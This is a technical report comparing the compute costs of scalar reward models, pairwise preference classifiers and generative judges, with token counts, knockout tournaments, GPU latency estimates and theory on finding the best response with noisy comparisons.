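# The compute cost of pairwise preference models and scalar reward models in training and best-of-n selection

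## What scalar and pairwise reward models are and when they are called

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a language model's response to a prompt is. Developers need one when no rule can check the answer, such as when judging which of two condolence letters is kinder. They collect human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its output in place of further human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that output is the reward the language model is trained to increase. Developers also use reward models to choose among finished responses.

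A *scalar reward model* takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and indicates which is better, or gives the probability that the first one is. Judging 16 responses takes 16 scores with a scalar model, or 120 comparisons with a pairwise model if every response is compared with every other. This report covers how much compute pairwise comparison takes in practice, what it improves, and whether the compute required explains which kind of model developers use.

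### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry formula

Both kinds of model learn from the same data, triplets of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The usual reason for this format is that people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). Annotators often supply more detail than the triplet keeps. Annotators for the early Claude models used an 8-point scale with no option for a tie, according to Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sped up collection by having labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow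 instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

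A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 means little without the scores of other responses to that prompt.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. For each triplet the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

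The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected response 2 points higher.

The scores come from a modified language model. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The InstructGPT team removed that layer and had the model output a single number. In the now standard version, a small linear layer (the "head") reads the internal state at the last token of the response and returns the score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for this version. During training, the network processes the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response separately, and the two scores are combined only when the loss subtracts one from the other. People sometimes call this a pairwise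 loss because it compares two scores, but the trained model is a scalar reward model, which can score a single response without comparing it to another.

### Reading two responses together

A pairwise preference model is a classifier that takes a prompt and two responses as input and compares the responses inside the network. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs. PairRM, a model from 2023, joins the prompt and both responses into one sequence with separator tokens, and a classification head on the last token predicts the preference. The other design puts the same three texts in an instruction ("output 1 or 2") and uses the model's raw output for a chosen token as the preference score.

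Swapping the responses should turn a 70% preference into a 30% one. A scalar model always does this because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, but a pairwise classifier isn't guaranteed to. Language models typically use causal attention, which prevents the computation at each token from using later tokens. The network can therefore use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the responses also changes the position information attached to each token. Developers shuffle the order in the training data to counter this, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output stays highly asymmetric.

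A judge's verdict can change when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three general-purpose language models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25% of the pairs, Qwen-3-4B on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%. Some of that inconsistency came from randomness in the models' sampling. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched sampling off when testing judges they had trained at Meta specifically for comparison, using both orders in training. Their 70-billion-parameter judge still reversed its verdict on 22% of pairs in a benchmark of mostly checkable tasks. An 8-billion-parameter version did so on 37%, which fell to 29% when the team rewarded the judge in training only for getting both orders right.

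A judge's lean towards the first or second response can't be measured once and subtracted, because it varies between judges and seems to vary between datasets. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), on a dataset of summaries, the same model chose the second summary in 83% of the 329 comparisons where order affected its answer. Claude-Haiku-4.5 also leaned strongly towards the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no lean. The contrast for GPT-4o-mini may partly be noise, since 29 questions is a small sample, but the differences between judges within each study are hard to dismiss.

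*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order of the responses matters most when they are close in quality. Developers most need the comparison in these cases, and responses sampled from one model are usually this close. Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when Feng and colleagues had six models of very different ability write the answers, and on 25% when one model wrote all six.

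The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and then either average the two probabilities or count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts differ.

### Generative judges

A *generative judge* is a language model that writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. It can compare two responses or give a single response a mark out of ten. The best-known prompt for one, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, shows the model a question and two answers and asks for a short explanation followed by a fixed code for "A", "B" or "tie". Because of prompts like this, people often treat "generative" and "pairwise" as the same thing.

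| | Reads one response | Reads two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a number from an output head | scalar reward model | pairwise classifier such as PairRM |
| Writes out its verdict | one-response generative judge | two-response generative judge |

Whitehouse and colleagues built both generative versions from the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. For the one-response judge, they had the model mark each response in a pair separately from 0 to 10 and rewarded it if the right response got the higher mark. Because this judge sees one response at a time, order can't affect its marks, but it can give both responses the same mark. The 70-billion-parameter version did so on 14% of pairs. It ranked 65% of pairs correctly, while the two-response judge was right in both orders on 61%. Breaking ties by coin toss would raise the one-response judge to about 72%, close to the two-response judge's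 average of 72.6% when it sees a single order, so reading the responses together barely improved accuracy on this benchmark.

Some judges return scores, as scalar models do, but read more than one response at a time, as pairwise models do. DeepSeek's reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) can take any number of responses in one input and writes a separate score for each. Because the responses share an input, their order can affect the scores, so the team shuffles them between repeated samples. The order of the scoring rubric can also affect results, even when a judge sees only one response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings under a fixed and a balanced ordering of the rubric, and the top-ranked response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

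### Preferences that run in a circle

There is one thing a pairwise model can do that a scalar model can't, however well anyone trains it. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of compound interest and gets three responses:

- A is the most accurate, B comes next, and C is the least accurate.
- B is the clearest, then C, then A.
- C is the shortest, then A, then B.

An annotator compares responses on accuracy, clarity and length, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. Response A beats B on accuracy and length, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and length. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle, which makes the preferences *intransitive*.

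If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scalar scores can reproduce those preferences. The first two require $r_A > r_B$ and $r_B > r_C$, which imply $r_A > r_C$, but the third requires $r_C > r_A$. A pairwise model can reproduce all three because it can give a separate output for each pair.

Training a scalar model on such data still runs without an error message. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss finds the closest set of preferences that scores can express, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If, in the example above, annotators make each of the three choices 80% of the time and the data contains the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives all three responses the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, as if the annotators had no preference.

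Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that they built to be cyclic. Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices correctly, while an alternative that represents each response as a vector instead of a single number got 100%. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is a bit harsh. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, so if the pairs occur equally often, the highest possible accuracy is 67%, and three of the four models came close to it. Because the datasets were built to be cyclic, the experiment also doesn't show how often real preferences are.

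People do have cyclic preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites empirical studies of human choice going back to 1969. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, gives the same explanation as the example above, that objects have several aspects of interest and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. But a cycle in a judge's verdicts may also be an error. Feng and colleagues collected 30 verdicts per question (six answers, 15 pairs, both orders) and counted how many would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the average was 1.1 when the answers came from different models and 4.1 when they all came from one. This count includes both order reversals and true cycles. It fell by 11% when the judge first wrote a rubric for the question and applied it to every pair, which suggests that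 some of the inconsistency came from standards that shifted between comparisons. A pairwise model's ability to represent cycles is useful only to the extent that the cycles are present in the human preferences it is meant to predict.

### Where a pipeline calls the model

Developers call reward models at four points, and the number of responses per prompt differs a good deal between them.

**Labelling data.** A judge can replace human annotators in deciding which response to record as chosen and which as rejected. Each prompt usually has two responses, sometimes a handful. Developers need to label the dataset only once and can then reuse it.

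In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward or preference model ranks first, either to show to a user or to use as training material. The order of the other responses doesn't matter. Typical values of $n$ are about 4 to 64, though researchers sometimes use hundreds.

**Rewarding a rollout group.** In many current forms of reinforcement learning, each training step samples a set of responses to the same prompt, called the *rollout group*, and rewards each response relative to the others. Groups of 8 or 16 are common, and some are as large as 64. Unlike best-of-n selection, this requires a usable score for every response, even the bad ones, and the scoring is repeated for every prompt at every step.

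To evaluate two language models against each other, a judge typically compares one response from each. Feng and colleagues put the cost of a full run of their benchmark, which takes 19,500 judgments, at under $7 with an inexpensive commercial model.

The compute each call takes depends on whether the model only reads text or also writes it. In *prefill*, a language model processes all its input tokens in parallel. *Prefix caching* stores the computation for the start of an input so that other inputs with the same start, such as several comparisons under one prompt, can reuse it. In *decoding*, the model writes output tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Scalar reward models and pairwise classifiers need only prefill. A generative judge that reasons before its verdict also has to decode that reasoning. In Whitehouse and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judges, the reasoning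 settled at around 500 tokens for most of the two-response versions and 300 to 400 for the one-response version.

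## Calculating the cost: model calls, tokens and waiting time

Suppose a language model (the *policy*) has written $n$ responses of $L$ tokens each to a prompt of $P$ tokens. A scalar reward model reads the prompt and one response per call, so it needs $n$ calls and reads $n(P+L)$ tokens in total. A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and two responses per call, or $P+2L$ tokens, and the number of calls depends on which pairs the developer compares. An *all-pairs comparison* takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, or $n(n-1)$ if the model compares each pair in both orders.

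A developer who needs only the best of $n$ responses can hold a *knockout tournament* instead of comparing all pairs. The developer pairs off the responses, keeps the winners, and repeats until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one response, so the tournament takes $n-1$ calls. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, but this doesn't require comparing all pairs either. In an *anchor comparison*, the model compares every response with one fixed reference response, and in a *ring comparison*, it compares each response with the next one in a circle. Both take $n$ calls. A developer can also draw $m$ random opponents for each response, which takes $nm$ calls.

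Take a prompt of 500 tokens and 16 responses of 1,000 tokens, and assume that the model processes every input from scratch, with no caching of repeated text:

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scoring | $n$ | $n(P+L)$ | 24,000 |
| Knockout | $n-1$ | $(n-1)(P+2L)$ | 37,500 |
| Ring, or one anchor | $n$ | $n(P+2L)$ | 40,000 |
| Four random opponents each | $4n$ | $4n(P+2L)$ | 160,000 |
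| All pairs, one order | $n(n-1)/2$ | $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}(P+2L)$ | 300,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | $n(n-1)$ | $n(n-1)(P+2L)$ | 600,000 |

The policy had to write 16,000 tokens to produce these responses. For every token it wrote, a scalar model reads 1.5, a knockout reads 2.3, and an all-pairs comparison reads 19 in one order or 38 in both. With the same prompt and response lengths, the totals for other values of $n$ are:

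| | $n=4$ | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the policy writes | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Scalar scoring | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| Knockout | 7,500 | 17,500 | 37,500 | 157,500 |
| All pairs, one order | 15,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 | 5,040,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 30,000 | 140,000 | 600,000 | 10,080,000 |

Dividing the all-pairs formula by the scalar one gives

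$$\frac{n-1}{2}\cdot\frac{P+2L}{P+L}$$

The second fraction lies between 1 (for very long prompts) and 2 (for very short ones), and is 5/3 here, so almost all of the growth comes from the number of pairs. Comparing all pairs takes 2.5 times as much compute as scalar scoring with four responses, which many developers could accept, and 52.5 times as much with 64.

A knockout in one order always reads less than twice as many tokens as scalar scoring, whatever the value of $n$. It can even read fewer, because it repeats the prompt one time less. This happens when $P$ is greater than $(n-2)L$. For 16 summaries of 500 tokens each, written from a 20,000-token document, scalar scoring reads 328,000 tokens and a knockout reads 315,000. (Caching the document would shrink both totals and remove this advantage.)

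### Where the quadratic cost comes from

The cost of a pairwise model grows with the square of the number of responses when it compares every pair. This quadratic growth is the usual argument against pairwise models. Zhang and colleagues make it when they contrast the $O(K)$ cost of a Bradley-Terry model for $K$ responses with the $O(K^2)$ cost of a pairwise one, but they apply the quadratic cost to cases where the developer wants "to fully capture the preference relations" among the responses. Best-of-n selection doesn't require that, so it can use a pairwise model without comparing every pair.

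*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a generative judge that compares two responses at a time, which its developers used for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. To pick the best of 32 answers, they ran a knockout, which takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to compare all pairs. A knockout is somewhat less reliable, since one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. For reinforcement learning, they needed a rating for every response, so they sampled groups of eight and drew four random opponents for each response. That makes 32 matches, while comparing all pairs once takes only 28. The developers present this kind of sampling as a way to reduce computation, which it doesn't do at that group size unless they merged repeated pairings. It does in larger groups, such as 64 responses, where drawing four opponents each makes 256 matches instead of 2,016.

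A model can also score all $n$ responses together in one input, which takes one call and $P+nL$ tokens. In the example, that is 16,500 tokens, about 31% fewer than scalar scoring. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a 4-billion-parameter reward model that handles images and video. As the number of responses grew, the time and compute needed to score them together stayed nearly constant, while the time and compute needed to score them one at a time grew linearly. The token count can stay that flat only if the prompt is much longer than the responses combined, which is plausible when the prompt contains a video but not for most chat.

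### From tokens to operations

Tokens are a good measure of compute because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the operations per token in a forward pass (one run through the network, without training) as

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,T\,d$$

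where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $T$ the length of the input in tokens and $d$ the width of the model's internal state. The first term is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. With a reward model of that size, scalar scoring in the example takes about $3.8\times10^{14}$ operations, a knockout $6.0\times10^{14}$ and all pairs in one order $4.8\times10^{15}$. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, $N$ counts only the parameters that the token activates.

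The second term is the compute used by attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention compute per token grows with the length of the input, so a pairwise model uses somewhat more compute per token than a scalar one. "All the Transformer Math You Need to Know", a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other arithmetic as $T/8d$ for a typical modern design, counting attention between all pairs of tokens. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of an open-weights coding model, halves the attention term because causal attention needs only half of those pairs, which makes the ratio $T/16d$.

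For a width of 4,096, common in models of about 8 billion parameters, attention adds 2.3% to the compute for a 1,500-token input and 3.8% for a 2,500-token one. This difference is too small to matter unless responses contain long reasoning. With 16,000-token responses, attention adds 25% when the model reads one response and 50% when it reads two, so the pairwise model uses about 20% more compute per token than the scalar model. Attention becomes significant at shorter response lengths in joint scoring, because all the responses share one long input. In the 16-response example, it cancels about half of the compute saved by processing fewer tokens.

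The size of the judge matters as much as the number of tokens, and developers often choose a judge much smaller than the policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 175 billion parameters, because this saved a lot of compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. In the 16-response example, scalar scoring with a 6-billion-parameter judge would take about 5% as many operations as a 175-billion-parameter policy used to write the responses, and comparing all pairs in one order would take 64%. With a judge as large as the policy, these figures would be 150% and almost 1,900%. A small enough judge can therefore make even all-pairs comparison practical, provided that it judges well enough.

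### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative judge also has to write its verdicts. If each verdict takes 1,000 tokens, a judge that sees one response at a time writes 16,000 tokens in the 16-response example, as many as the policy wrote. A judge that compares two responses at a time writes 15,000 tokens in a knockout, 120,000 for all pairs in one order, and 240,000 for all pairs in both orders. Sampling each verdict several times and taking a majority vote, as "Reward Reasoning Model" does in some tests, multiplies these totals by the number of samples.

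Writing a token also takes more GPU time than reading one, although the arithmetic per token is about the same. Prefill, when the model reads its input, keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fully busy. During decoding, when the model writes its output, the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory at every step, and each step produces only one token per sequence. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of energy use, describes a short phase at high power followed by a long phase at lower power, in which the GPU spends most of its time loading data.

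Servers reduce the waste by decoding many sequences together, so that they all share one fetch of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on a single GPU with short inputs:

$$\text{GPU-seconds per written token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $b$ is the number of sequences the server decodes together, $B$ is the GPU's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $C$ is the number of operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. They are equal when $b = pC/2B$, which is about 300 sequences for an NVIDIA H100 with 16-bit weights. A judge that writes one verdict at a time uses about 1/300 of that GPU's arithmetic capacity.

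Decoding more sequences together doesn't entirely remove the problem. The model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, and it rereads them at each step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) points out that sequences can't share these reads the way they share reads of the weights, because each sequence has its own keys and values. The reads also grow with the length of the input, so they are larger when the input contains two responses.

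How much more a written token costs depends on the hardware and on how fast the developer needs it. Erdil's model implies a factor of about three when a provider spreads a large model over many GPUs to write as fast as possible. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which measured vision-language models on small edge devices, puts the difference in time at ten or more. Those devices serve one request at a time, so they are close to the worst case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes converting written tokens into the number of read tokens that would cost the same, so that a single figure covers both. With factors of 3 and 10, the example comes to:

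| Method | Read | Written | Total at 3 | Total at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 24,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| One-response generative judge | 24,000 | 16,000 | 72,000 | 184,000 |
| Two-response judge, knockout | 37,500 | 15,000 | 82,500 | 187,500 |
| Two-response judge, all pairs in one order | 300,000 | 120,000 | 660,000 | 1,500,000 |

Replacing the scalar model with a generative judge that reads one response at a time increases the compute used for judging by a factor of three to eight, before any responses are compared with each other. Moving from that judge to one that compares two responses in a knockout adds another 2% to 15%. Comparing all pairs instead of running a knockout then multiplies the total by eight. Comparisons between "scalar" and "pairwise" models often mix these steps, because many recent pairwise judges also write out their reasoning. Switching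 from a scalar model to a reasoning judge that compares all pairs combines both large increases, and the larger one could be avoided by comparing only the pairs needed for a knockout.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything*, as others do, that comparing every pair of ten responses requires 45 comparisons, which takes too much time and compute if each one involves long reasoning. Their own judge reads all ten responses at once and writes a single evaluation of at most 2,048 tokens. Their argument against comparing all pairs is fair for reinforcement learning, which would repeat the comparisons for every prompt at every step. It doesn't apply to a ring comparison, which needs ten judgments, the same number as a judge that scores one response at a time.

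Yu and colleagues also left pairwise judges out of the tests on their own benchmark, saying that comparing long lists pair by pair had become computationally infeasible. That reason is harder to accept, because judging all 31,806 preference pairs in the benchmark would cost around $11 at the rate of Feng and colleagues' benchmark (under $7 for 19,500 judgments). A judge that reasons at length would cost much more, but evaluating a model once costs far less than rewarding every step of a training run.

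### Total work and waiting time

Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel, as well as on the total compute. All-pairs judgments don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they can all run at once. A knockout has to finish each round before starting the next. With $n$ responses it has about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so 16 responses need four rounds (of eight, four, two and one comparisons) and 64 need six.

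Erdil's formula, extended to include the stored keys and values, gives a rough idea of the times. Take a judge with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B and 16-bit weights, running on H100s that do about $10^{15}$ operations and read about 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading a 2,500-token pair takes 0.04 seconds. Writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 4.8 seconds, because the GPU has to fetch 16 gigabytes of weights for each token. The shortest possible times for the 16-response example are then:

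| Method | One GPU | One GPU per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 0.4 s | 0.02 s |
| Pairwise classifier, knockout | 0.6 s | 0.16 s |
| Pairwise classifier, all pairs | 4.9 s | 0.04 s |
| One-response generative judge | 6.4 s | 4.9 s |
| Two-response generative judge, knockout | 22 s | 20 s |
| Two-response generative judge, all pairs | 24 s | 4.9 s |

Real systems are slower than these ideal figures, but probably not drastically so. When Erdil compared a slightly fuller version of the formula with published speeds for Llama 3 8B and 70B, the fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware came within about a factor of two of the maximum speed it predicted.

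Running all the comparisons at once saves no time for a pairwise classifier on one GPU. Processing the input already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so eight times as many tokens take eight times as long. A knockout is slower than running all the comparisons at once only when many GPUs are idle, and then by about a tenth of a second.

With a generative judge, however, comparing all pairs on a single GPU takes only slightly longer than a knockout, despite involving eight times as many tokens. Generating text leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, so 120 verdicts can share each read of the weights. Comparing all pairs would be much faster than the knockout if the GPU didn't also have to read the stored keys and values, which make up about three quarters of the data it reads. With enough GPUs, comparing all pairs takes as long as one verdict, while the knockout takes as long as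 four, because its rounds must run in sequence.

Which of these quantities matters most depends on the use. If a user is waiting for the best of 16 answers, an extra 15 seconds may be worse than a larger bill. A training run usually has hundreds of prompts to judge, and their knockouts can run in parallel, so the GPUs can process matches from other tournaments between the rounds of any one. Total work then matters more than the number of rounds, and the knockout regains most of its advantage.

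Judging takes up a larger share of the total time when responses are generated more efficiently. On one H100, a policy of the same size as the judge needs about 5.4 seconds to generate 16 responses together. Scalar scoring adds 7% to that time, a knockout tournament with a pairwise classifier adds 11%, and comparing all pairs with the classifier adds 90%. But a training run can decode many more responses at once, and with 256 at a time, generation takes only about 0.9 seconds per group of 16. Larger batches don't speed up the classifiers in the same way, so scalar scoring now adds about 40%, and comparing all pairs takes five times as long as generating the responses.

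### Training the reward model itself

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading. The forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and needs about twice as many operations. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the total at about $6N$ operations per token. How To Scale Your Model explains that the backward pass needs about twice as many because it calculates two derivatives for each matrix multiplication, one for the weights and one for the inputs. This applies equally to scalar and pairwise models.

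With ordinary data, where each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, a pairwise classifier takes no more compute to train than a scalar model unless the responses are very long. The scalar model makes two passes over $P+L$ tokens, for a total of 3,000 tokens in the example. The pairwise model makes one pass over $P+2L$, or 2,500, because it processes the prompt only once. Attention narrows this gap slightly and reverses it for very long responses. With the same prompt and 8,000-token responses, the pairwise model needs about 8% more operations. Training on both orders of every pair would double the pairwise model's compute, but developers can instead shuffle the order at random and make one pass per pair.

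Meta got the same saving with a scalar model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put each prompt and all its responses into a single row during training, with the responses in random order, instead of giving each response its own row. Some prompts had a third response, which an annotator had made by editing the chosen one. With a 500-token prompt and three 1,000-token responses, the single row contains 3,500 tokens instead of 4,500. Meta describes this as an approximation to scoring the responses separately, and found that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

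The scalar model has an advantage when annotators rank more than two responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. A scalar model needs only $K$ passes to train on all of them, because it scores each response once and that score is used in $K-1$ comparisons. A pairwise model needs a separate pass for every comparison. For nine responses, the scalar model processes 13,500 tokens and the pairwise model 90,000, nearly seven times as many. Training the pairwise model only on neighbours in the ranking reduces this to eight passes and 20,000 tokens, but leaves out the easier comparisons between distant ranks.

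The InstructGPT team relied on this in 2022 when they trained a reward model on their labelers' rankings. They had first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones) after a single pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains why in a footnote. A response from a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so shuffling can lead to eight separate updates on the same text within one pass, and the model tended to overfit if it saw the data more than once.

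The paper's solution was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each response once, the loss combines the scores in all the possible pairs, and one update follows. This stopped the overfitting, gave much better accuracy on held-out data and took much less compute. For nine responses, the paper counts nine passes (one per response) instead of 36 (one per comparison). Scoring both responses afresh in every comparison would take 72 passes.

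The team also divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate training. Without the division, a ranking of nine responses, which yields 36 comparisons, would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which yields six.

A developer of a pairwise classifier could copy part of this method by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch and averaging them, which should help against overfitting there too. This can't reduce the number of passes, because the classifier doesn't score single responses and so has no scores to reuse.

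For generative judges, writing the verdicts is again the part of training that takes the most compute. Developers often train these judges by reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several verdicts on the same input and training reinforces the correct ones. Yu and colleagues sampled 20 evaluations per example. If a two-response judge did the same with 1,000-token verdicts, it would write 20,000 tokens for each training pair and then train on 20 sequences of 3,500 tokens, or 70,000 in all, compared with 2,500 for the classifier. A one-response judge trained this way writes about as much per verdict and needs two sets of verdicts to cover a pair.

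Developers train a reward model once but may call it millions of times, so the calls soon take more compute than the training. Training a scalar model on 100,000 preference pairs with the lengths in the example takes as many operations as scoring 37,500 groups of 16 responses. Training a pairwise classifier on the same pairs takes as many as judging 20,000 groups by knockout, or only 2,500 by comparing all pairs. InstructGPT's dataset for reinforcement learning contained 31,000 prompts. One pass through a dataset of that size, comparing all pairs of 16 responses per prompt, would take about twelve times as many operations as training the classifier.

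## Theory: how few comparisons are enough to find the best response

If a judge never makes a mistake and its preferences contain no cycles, a knockout tournament finds the best of $n$ responses in $n-1$ comparisons. No method can guarantee the result with fewer. Each comparison has one loser, so after $n-2$ comparisons at least two responses haven't lost to anything, and either could still be the best. Even confirming that a given response is the best takes $n-1$ comparisons if no error is allowed, a result that Ben-Or (1995) credits to Rabin in 1972.

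Ranking all the responses takes more comparisons than finding the best one. There are $n!$ possible orders, and each verdict can at best halve the number still possible, so a full ranking needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. For 16 responses this is 44.25, so at least 45 comparisons are needed. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs more than 49. A perfect judge could rank all 16 responses with fewer than half of the 120 possible comparisons, and find the best one with an eighth of them. A developer who only wants the best response has reason to make more than 15 comparisons only if the judge makes mistakes or its preferences are cyclic.

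### Adding mistakes

Suppose the judge picks the better response 80% of the time and its judgments are independent. In a knockout tournament of 16 responses, the best response has to win four matches, so it wins the tournament with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

A sequential scan also uses 15 comparisons. It keeps a running champion, which meets the other responses one at a time in random order. If the best response is first in line, it has to win all 15 matches. If it is in position $k$, for $k$ of 2 or more, it has to beat the current champion and then hold off the $16-k$ responses behind it, which takes $17-k$ wins. Averaging over the 16 positions gives

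$$\frac{1}{16}\left(0.8^{15}+\sum_{j=1}^{15}0.8^{j}\right)\approx 0.24$$

The scan does worse because the best response goes through 8.4 comparisons on average instead of four, and an error in any of them can eliminate it.

Taking a majority vote of three judgments in each match makes the result more reliable. The vote is right if at least two of the judgments are right, which has probability $0.8^3 + 3\times0.8^2\times0.2 = 0.896$. The best response then wins the knockout, which takes 45 judgments in total, with probability $0.896^4 \approx 0.64$.

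Spreading the votes evenly is wasteful, though. The first round has eight matches, and only one of them involves the best response. The final is a single match, and the best response is in it if it has survived that long, so extra votes there cost little and protect it directly. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, describe a tournament modelled on the NBA championship, with one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. For 16 responses this takes 37 judgments and succeeds with probability $0.8\times0.896\times0.942\times0.967\approx0.65$, slightly better than three votes everywhere and cheaper. The difference is larger with 64 responses:

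| Method | Judgments, $n=16$ | Finds the best | Judgments, $n=64$ | Finds the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential scan | 15 | 0.24 | 63 | 0.06 |
| Knockout | 15 | 0.41 | 63 | 0.26 |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 45 | 0.64 | 189 | 0.52 |
| Knockout, 1, 3, 5, … votes per match | 37 | 0.65 | 177 | 0.63 |

Comparing all pairs once and choosing the response with the most wins does badly by this measure. With 16 responses, it finds the best one about 43% of the time (an approximate calculation), hardly better than a plain knockout that makes an eighth as many judgments. The best response wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average and the second-best wins 11.4, and chance can easily reverse a gap that small. The extra judgments do make a bad winner less likely, because a mediocre response can win a knockout with four lucky verdicts but will rarely get the most wins when compared with all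 15 others.

### How far repetition has to go

A simple way to make a tournament reliable is to repeat each comparison until an error in any match is unlikely. With $n$ responses and an allowed failure probability $Q$, this takes on the order of $n\log(n/Q)$ judgments, because each match needs more judgments as the number of matches grows. Feige and colleagues proved that sorting requires this many, but finding the best response takes only on the order of $n\log(1/Q)$, so the number of judgments per response doesn't have to grow with $n$.

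The NBA-style tournament shows why. It uses $n\sum_i (2i-1)/2^i$ comparisons in total, which stays below $3n$ however many rounds there are. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, its chance of finding the best response levels off at about 0.62 as rounds are added, instead of falling towards zero. The developer can make the failure probability as small as they want by multiplying the number of comparisons in every round by the same large enough factor.

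Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out how the number depends on the judge's error rate $e$. If a method makes $m$ judgments on average on the hardest input, its probability of failure there is at least

$$\frac14\exp\left(-\frac{mD}{n}\right),\qquad D=(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For an 80% judge, $D$ is 0.83, so finding the best of 16 responses with 95% certainty takes at least 31 judgments. For a 60% judge, it takes at least 318. A simple method needs many more. With the 80% judge, a knockout with 11 votes per match reaches 95% certainty in 165 judgments, though it could need fewer if each vote ended once the majority was settled.

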